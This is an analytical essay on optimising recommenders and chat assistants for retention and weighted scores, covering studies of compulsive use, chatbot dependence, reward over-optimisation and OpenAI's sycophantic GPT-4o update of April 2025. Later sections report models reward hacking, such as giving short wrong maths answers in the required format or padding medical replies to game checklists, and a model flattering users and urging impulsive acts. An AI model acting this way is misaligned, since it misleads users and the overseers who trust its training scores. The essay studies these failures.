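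Content can also become more valuable as it becomes more tempting. If $\bar v$ in the example were $1.5 + 0.4p$, the benefit would rise from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, then fall to zero near $p = 0.9$. Longer sessions would indicate more benefit up to $p = 0.5$ and less benefit after that, and the platform couldn't tell from session lengths which side of that point it was on.

### When opening the app reveals benefit

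In this model the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so anyone who opens it expects to benefit. This is the best argument for preferring retention to minutes of viewing. But if circumstances never change, the user in the table opens the app every day whether the benefit is 5 or 1, so retention shows only that the benefit is positive, not how large it is.

Return visits are more informative when the value of people's other activities, $W$, varies. Suppose $W$ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 on a given day. The user opens the app when $W$ is below $15/(10 + p/(1-p))$. This happens every day at $p = 0$, on 86% of days at $p = 0.5$ and on 57% at $p = 0.8$. As $p$ rises, sessions get longer and visits become rarer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look for this pattern by tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

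Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, go further and estimate benefit from the timing of visits. In their model, each past visit at time $t'$ raises the rate at which the user comes back at time $t$:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate, $\alpha_1$ is the number of extra visits that impulse produces, and $\alpha_2$ is the number that benefit produces. Both numbers depend on what the user saw. The key assumption is that $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, so the effect of impulse fades faster. Suppose it halves every six hours, while the effect of benefit halves every ten days. After a day, 6% of the effect of impulse and 93% of the effect of benefit remain, so the model attributes most of next week's visits to benefit.

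Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, visit times are enough to tell whether people return because of benefit or impulse. In simulations, ranking by estimated benefit served users much better than ranking by engagement. But the simulated users followed the model, which assumes that the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, in which people may return for reasons that have little to do with what happened on the platform.

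Habit makes people open an app whether or not they expect to gain from it. Suppose that on 70% of days the user in the example opens the app automatically, before the reflective self can decide. At $p = 0.8$ the user then opens it on 87% of days, about as often as a user without the habit does at $p = 0.5$. Retention is about the same for both, but when $W$ is 1, a session is worth 1 to the user with the habit and 4 to the user without it.

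A lack of alternatives also raises retention without any improvement in the app, because it lowers $W$. If a person's friends all start arranging their evenings on one service, staying away becomes worse for that person, so they visit more.

### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment designed to measure habit formation and self-control problems separately. In the paper, *habit formation* means that using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, and a *self-control problem* means using something more than one would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

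To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the control group, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a method that treats a slow-fading tendency to return as a sign of benefit. Because the effect of habit lasted for weeks, the method could count habit as benefit too. Habit isn't always harmful, though. People may come back because they have learned how to get more out of a service.

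To measure self-control, the economists let another random group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits low enough to matter and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could stop whenever they liked.

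Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure is higher than 22 minutes because overuse today raises demand tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers walked them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect of the tool. But adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. Because the estimate is in minutes, it doesn't show how many visits people would rather not have made.

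In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Most thought their phone made their life better, and 19% thought it made their life worse.

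People can overuse an app and still be better off with it. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Retention may therefore be a fair sign that an app is worth having, but it may not be a good way to decide which features to strengthen.

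### What happens when people stop

If people mostly returned out of compulsion, a break should make them feel better. The largest test of this took place before the 2020 US election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% of these users for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for one week, so that everyone went through a deactivation.

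Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. An index of the three answers was 0.060 standard deviations better in the group that left Facebook for longer, and 0.041 better in the equivalent Instagram group. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

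The gains were similarly modest in the experiment on self-control. Paying people to cut down improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to be statistically significant.

Small average gains from taking a break are hard to reconcile with the view that most users can't stop using something that makes them miserable, but a minority could still be seriously harmed. If a break improved the emotional state of one user in five by 0.3 standard deviations and did nothing for the others, the average gain would be 0.06 standard deviations.

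The deactivation study also compares each platform with whatever people did instead. Other apps took up most of the time people saved by leaving Facebook and all of the time saved by leaving Instagram. If those apps were equally compulsive, the comparison would miss the harm they have in common with the platforms. The sample also leaves out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit. These may be the people who gain most from the platform or those who find it hardest to leave.

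### Chatbot use and dependence

Companies can also tune chat assistants to bring people back, and some users become attached to them. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content, and surveyed 4,076 people. They compared people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day with a random sample of voice users.

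Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The heaviest users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. A company that counts sessions gives heavy users much more influence over its weights than one that counts users.

In the partner study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly on average,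 but because there was no group without a chatbot, nobody can say whether ChatGPT was the reason.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People talked longest with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less dependent than those with text. This comparison is imperfect because the voice affected how long people talked. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the version people use most is always the one they depend on most.

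Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, distinguished wanting an AI companion from liking it. They adjusted the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

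After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the versions that sought a relationship were rated 11 points more engaging than those that avoided one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Participants became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people 6 points more eager for AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

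Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own ratings changed, using sadness at the end of conversations as the measure of wanting:

| | Wanted it more over time | Did not want it more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liked it more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Return would be most misleading as a sign of benefit for the 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions caused only part of this, producing one extra case for every 23 people (about 4 percentage points) compared with the cold versions. The difference was one extra case for every 11 people when those who had a warm version and talked about personal matters were compared with those who had a cold version and talked about politics. Some of the 23% may also be due to chance, because changes in one person's ratings are noisy.

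In the largest group, liking and wanting the model increased together, as they would if people were benefiting. The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Because the researchers scheduled the conversations, the trial didn't measure how often people would have come back on their own. It measured wanting from what they reported and from whether they chose to say goodbye at the end.

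Other evidence on companions is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Frictionless Love* (2026) found that users of AI companions report companionship and emotional connection, but also distraction, stress and harm to their relationships with people. People can also use chatbots compulsively without becoming attached to them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who keep asking a chatbot questions until they neglect their responsibilities. Their logs could look like those of people who are learning a lot.

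### Ways to tell the two apart

A platform can ask users how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answer with the time they spent. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the difference is the unwanted part of the session. Reducing it to zero would be a poor goal, because it is also zero for someone who never visits. In the example where tempting content was also better, the user gained most with one unwanted item per session.

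Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop using. But people don't fully recognize their own overuse. In the experiment on self-control, the control group underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

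Unwanted use sometimes shows in behaviour, and reducing it can raise retention. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* surveyed more than 10,000 people and found that many carry on with items after losing interest. When a large video platform's recommender was changed to stop treating such viewing as interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. The same method would probably miss content that people find gripping while they watch but regret afterwards.

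Time limits are stronger evidence than survey answers, because people who set them give something up. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people adopt time limits as a platform optimises for engagement. The absence of limits proves little, because only people who recognise a problem will set them, and platforms often bury the setting in a menu. Most built-in limits are also easy to override at once. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants limits that they could extend only after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes. The delay is meant to make people decide a few minutes ahead, when they feel less temptation and their decision is closer to what they want on reflection.

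Adding a break to the feed applies the same idea to one session. In the example, 4 of the 14 items are unwanted at $p = 0.8$, and 1 of the 11 at $p = 0.5$. If a break at a random point returned control to the reflective self, 29% of users would leave in the first case and 9% in the second. The share who leave would estimate the share of unwanted use, though some people would leave because the interruption annoyed them. A break also can't show whether users wanted to open the app.

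Paying people to stop can reveal compulsion if the researcher offers the right choice. Allcott and colleagues had participants weigh a bonus for cutting down against a fixed payment, and 24% said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted the incentive. The price at which people would give up an app is harder to interpret, because benefit, craving and fear of missing out all raise it. The 2026 brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which users put a positive value on social media considered in isolation, but the total became negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use it.

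Measuring well-being after a break comes closest to measuring benefit itself, but it is slow and expensive, and it tests a whole app rather than a particular set of weights. To set weights by their effect on well-being, a platform would have to give random groups different weights for months and compare the results. If the effects were as small as those in the deactivation study, each group would need many thousands of people.

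Platforms can more easily separate prompted visits from unprompted ones. They can withhold notifications from a random group and see which visits disappear. Pinterest's badges brought in prompted visits, and a company could exclude such visits from the retention figure it fits its weights to. But a friend's message can prompt a visit that the user is glad to have made. An unprompted visit can also be pure habit. In the experiment on self-control, over 70% of participants often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up.

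The evidence is clearest when a user has already decided to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit which found that five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users said goodbye, and that these tactics increased engagement. A company has little justification for counting that extra time as a benefit to users.

### Court rulings and regulation

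In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. According to Allcott and colleagues, the case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first on social media addiction to reach trial, and thousands more are pending. They also cite the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act.

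Both decisions concern design, and neither makes it unlawful to target retention. But a company that launches whatever raises retention will tend to launch features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which critics call addictive. The risk of damages gives it a reason to find out why people come back.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent. Without that consent, a platform can't order a minor's feed with a formula fitted to retention, even if it could show that the minor benefits.

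Allcott and colleagues argue that law and research both need a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Their test is whether people would want the feature if they chose in advance. Both kinds of feature can raise retention, so a rise in retention is not enough to tell whether a feature is addictive.

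## What optimisation does to a weighted sum

Weights describe how the measures relate to user benefit in the feeds or chat replies that people have seen so far. A system that maximises the weighted sum changes what people see, so that relation can stop holding even if every weight was right at the start.

### When the score leaves something out

Suppose a service divides ten units of effort among three things its users value: entertainment, news of friends and accuracy. Benefit is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of effort on one of them helps less than the last. The service can measure only the first two, so its score is the sum of their square roots. It starts with two units on entertainment, two on news of friends and six on accuracy, then shifts effort towards whatever raises the score.

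| Effort | Score | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Benefit rises with the score at first, because the service had been neglecting entertainment and friends. Benefit peaks at an even split, then falls while the score keeps rising. A test of the first small step would have suggested that the score worked well.

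Changing the weights doesn't help. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two square roots, the highest score comes from

$$x_1 = \frac{10\,w_1^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{10\,w_2^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2}, \qquad x_3 = 0$$

For example, weights of 2 and 1 lead to (8, 2, 0) and a benefit of 4.24. Accuracy gets nothing under any positive weights, because the service can always raise the score by moving effort from accuracy to the other two.

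Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes, but raising any attribute uses up a limited shared resource. The score omits at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes. If the system settles on a state with the highest possible score, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise a scored one, which would increase the score.

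This doesn't always leave people worse off. If the service had started at (0.1, 0.1, 9.8), moving to (5, 5, 0) would have raised benefit from 3.76 to 4.47.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation pushes benefit below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level $u$, the possible states with a benefit of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set.) This tends to hold when each attribute adds less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring benefit below that level. In the example, effort on accuracy can't go below zero, which limits the loss. A real feed could do worse, because false posts can be harmful as well as useless.

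Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender that has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The score includes two of them, and benefit rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point whichever two the designer picks.

NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lists relevance to current real-world settings as one concern. The paper's theorem assumes that the system optimises the same score all the way to its maximum, whereas companies change their weights and often stop early. It therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not how much damage a particular system will do.

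The theory also suggests two repairs. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, and the score values the others correctly, any gain in the score is a gain in benefit. But it is hard to hold something constant without measuring it. The designer can instead keep changing what the score includes, using each attribute's *sensitivity*:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

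The sensitivity of attribute $s_i$ is the extra benefit $U$ from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources $C$ used. In the example it equals $1/(2\sqrt{x_i})$. At (2, 2, 6) the sensitivities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.20, so a designer who can score only two attributes is right to choose entertainment and friends. At (4, 4, 2) they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, so the score should include accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that scoring the most sensitive attributes raises benefit as long as each step is small and the system doesn't waste resources. The designer still has to find out how much users value something the service doesn't measure, which is a good reason to keep asking them.

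### The case for weaker incentives

Schools face a similar problem when they pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity or writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out how much an employer should pay for measured results when a worker also has an unmeasured task. If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

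$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much the worker's cost of extra effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it.

Suppose $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. If the tasks don't compete for the worker's attention, the ratio is 0 and the employer should pay the full value of 1. At a ratio of 0.5, the rate should be 0.5, and at a ratio of 1, the employer should pay nothing for measured results. If the tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the rate should exceed 1. If the worker dislikes risk, a noisier measure brings the rate closer to zero.

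Holmstrom and Milgrom get a stronger result for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not how carefully the work is done. If careless work is worthless to the client, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result assumes people are willing to do some good work without a bonus.

That assumption suits people who make videos or write posts better than software. Many creators care about their work, and a strong reward for clicks could crowd out that motive, but a ranking program has no such motive. Halving every weight also leaves its ranking unchanged, so a platform has to weaken the incentive in another way. It could fill some of the feed with recent posts from accounts the user follows, which would reduce what publishers gain by tailoring posts to the score. Developers of a chat assistant can stop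 training early or penalise the model for moving far from its starting version.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Optimisation can cause trouble even when no attribute has been left out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats as an open problem what a reward's good fit to past data guarantees once a system optimises that reward. One difficulty is that the highest-scoring items tend to be those whose scores are mistakenly high.

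Suppose an item's score is its value plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 items then has an average score of 2.2 and an average value of 1.1. With 1,000 items, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from more items makes the top score overstate the item's value by more, but users still get a better item on average.

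They can lose if the largest errors belong to bad items. Suppose one item in 1,000 is a trick with a score of 6 and a value of −2.

| Items to choose from | Chance of at least one trick | Average value of the top item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.42 |

An analyst checking a random sample would hardly notice the tricks, because they lower the correlation between score and value only from 0.71 to 0.69. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among the best responses matters, not its average error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, a score that is too high by the same amount for every item and so still ranks them all correctly.

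Optimisation can also push measures beyond the range of the data. Suppose the benefit of watching $m$ minutes a day is $0.08m - 0.0005m^2$, and the records cover people whose viewing is spread evenly between 10 and 60 minutes. A linear regression gives each minute a weight of 0.045 and explains 98% of the variation in benefit. If a new ranking raises someone's viewing from 60 minutes to 120, the regression predicts a gain of 2.7, but benefit falls from 3.0 to 2.4. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe saw a similar risk in weights learned from experiments, because some new changes have early effects far larger than any in the long tests.

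### How each source of weights fails

| Source of weights | Assumption | What optimisation breaks | First visible sign | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers | An action means the same thing after it starts to earn reach | Publishers and the ranking system find cheap ways to get the action, as with Facebook's weight on anger | The action becomes more common while survey answers about the same items get worse | Lower the weight and check the action against new survey answers |
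| Users or stakeholders | Exchange rates stated for small changes hold for large ones, and the list of measures is complete | The system moves to mixtures nobody had in mind and neglects whatever is not on the list | People give different weights when asked again, or prefer the old version in a blind comparison | Move in small steps, then ask again about the weights and about what is missing |
| Records or past experiments | The measures keep their past relation to the long-term target, and the target reflects benefit | Teams find ways to raise a measure that do nothing for the target | Early measures rise, but a long-running holdout comparison shows less gain than the weights predicted | Keep some long tests running, refit the weights and check the target against surveys |

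A company is most likely to notice a failure when the weights are learned, because it can eventually measure the long-term target and compare it with the prediction. Weights set by designers or users have no such check unless the company adds one. But a holdout comparison can't show that the target itself is wrong. Predicted and actual retention may agree perfectly even if people return out of compulsion.

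Teams can unintentionally make learned weights inaccurate, which Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming". This could happen in the earlier hypothetical example of weekly notifications. Suppose that in past tests, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with an extra half point on day 60, because better recommendations had raised both. The weekly notifications now raise day-7 activity by 4 points, so the old weight predicts a gain of 2 points on day 60. But the notifications arrive on days 56 and 63, so activity on day 60 may not rise.

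The team could detect this early by checking activity on days 6 and 8, which better recommendations should also raise. If the target had been activity on day 56, the long test would have confirmed the prediction, because a notification goes out that day as well. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a team that tries many changes and keeps those that raise day-7 activity will tend to keep some that work only on day 7.

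According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between a reward and the true goal grows with the strength of optimisation. Retraining the reward on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Combined rewards that rose while the true goal fell

Researchers can measure over-optimisation most precisely when they train language models on problems with known answers. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics. They gave equal weight to a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had started to give short wrong answers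 in the required format, which earned two of the three points.

Results on separate test problems show how much the weights mattered:

| | Before training | Equal weights | Double weight on accuracy | Weights adjusted during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 45.9 | 60.7 |
| Format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 70.2 |
| Length | 56.4 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 69.3 |
| Average of the three | 46.0 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 66.8 |

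The model became less accurate during training even when accuracy had twice the weight of each of the other two measures. Under those weights, a wrong answer that meets both of the other requirements scores the same as a correct answer that meets neither. The method in the last column raises the weight of any measure that lags, fluctuates or stops improving. It produced the most accurate model, but its average score was lower than with equal weights.

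The same study has cases where a plain sum worked. Equal weights raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%. In training for general conversation, helpfulness, correctness and coherence were highly correlated and all rose together. The conversation result is weaker evidence because the same reward model scored the replies in both training and testing, so the test wouldn't reveal a flaw in the reward model.

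Lowering the weight on an easy measure may only delay the problem. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a faulty reward for negative answers to mathematics problems. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, every weight they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a weight of 0.1 didn't have this effect, so a company can't assume a weight that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

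A small weight can fail to limit a measure's influence because of how training scales rewards. The program compares several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose it compares eight wrong answers, four of which score on a secondary measure. With a weight of 0.1, those four receive a reward of 0.1 and the others receive 0, which become +1 and −1 after scaling. A weight of 0.5 gives the same result. On hard questions, where no answer is correct, lowering the weight therefore doesn't reduce the measure's influence.

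Li and colleagues also tried a reward for keeping answers under 200 tokens. With equal weights, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers shrank to about nine tokens. It solved 22% of problems in four attempts, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. In most of these runs the easy measure rose first and correctness then fell, so a sudden jump in the easiest measure is a useful warning that correctness may fall. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a search agent, which improved on grounding, cost and redundancy while giving fewer correct answers.

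Medical advice is closer to what a chat assistant's users need. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on a weighted checklist for each question. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, including one against burying the referral in a long reply.

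The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting version helped only once the penalty was strong enough to stop it learning. Grouping the same criteria, so that a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that adding up the points was part of the cause. However, an AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, and in creative writing the judges nearly always preferred the trained model.

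The quality of the grading also affects when the reward and the goal diverge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model on weighted checklists with either a weak or a strong AI grader. With the weak grader, performance on an outside health benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the benchmark score was still improving when training ended. Even then, judges who compared answers without a checklist preferred the untrained model.

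Reward and accuracy can diverge much earlier in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal model whose training reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. Accuracy had already dropped to 44% by step 30, when the reward had barely changed.

A developer can detect this divergence by grading the model in two ways during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, with the grader used in training and a stronger one from another model family. A constant bias in either grader can't make one score rise while the other falls. A feed's developer could run a similar check by keeping one survey question out of the ranking formula and launch decisions. The training reward alone isn't enough to detect the divergence, because it was highest at or near the last checkpoint in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues'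 main runs.

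## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI added a new reward to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the resulting version within days. The update had made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. For example, when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More seriously, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

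### How the rewards changed

OpenAI first trains an updated model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape how the finished model behaves.

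The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Using this data was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. The update also added fresher data and changed the model's memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company didn't identify the primary signal or publish any of the weights.

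A signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and an honest reply scores 0.20 more than a flattering one on the primary signal. Three changes to the training favour the flattering reply by 0.10, 0.07 and 0.06. With any one or two of them, the honest reply still scores higher, so staff who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.03, and training starts to make flattery more likely.

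Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own post more cautiously called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem.

It is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the previous version, released in late March, was already too flattering. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal story that suggests an earlier source of the problem. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did little better on internal tests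 of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. This gap doesn't prove that the models were flattering users, who may have been responding to clearer writing, which the internal tests wouldn't have measured. Some staff had warned, however, that overusing such data could make the model unsafe.

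### The decision to launch

Engineers made many candidate versions for the April update. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of ChatGPT's users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for HH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
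| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testing (the "vibe check") | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in conversation | It felt off |

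The finding on daily return comes from four employees who spoke to the Times. OpenAI's post mentions only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the training error because it recorded the same kind of feedback that the training had just begun to reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn more of them even if its replies are no more useful. Whether people came back was a separate measure, but people can come back for praise as well as for help. Choosing the most popular of several candidates added to the problem, because any candidate that flattered people more had an advantage.

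OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it depended on its expert testers to notice the problem. Its Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users, as Fortune pointed out, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning as well as a vague sense that something was wrong. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it.

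OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that the model flattered them. One person testing a chatbot may take a compliment at face value, but the pattern is easier to see when thousands of people compare responses online. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the March version, known as GG, a process that took about 24 hours.

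GG was a flawed replacement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG rather than return to an earlier version, accepting some sycophancy to preserve GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Two separate errors

In training, OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight relative to the signal that restrained flattery. It then decided to launch because users approved of the model and came back to it, despite the testers' warning. Correcting either error might have kept HH from the public, since better weights might have left the testers with nothing to object to, and a different launch rule could have let their objection stop the release even with the bad weights.

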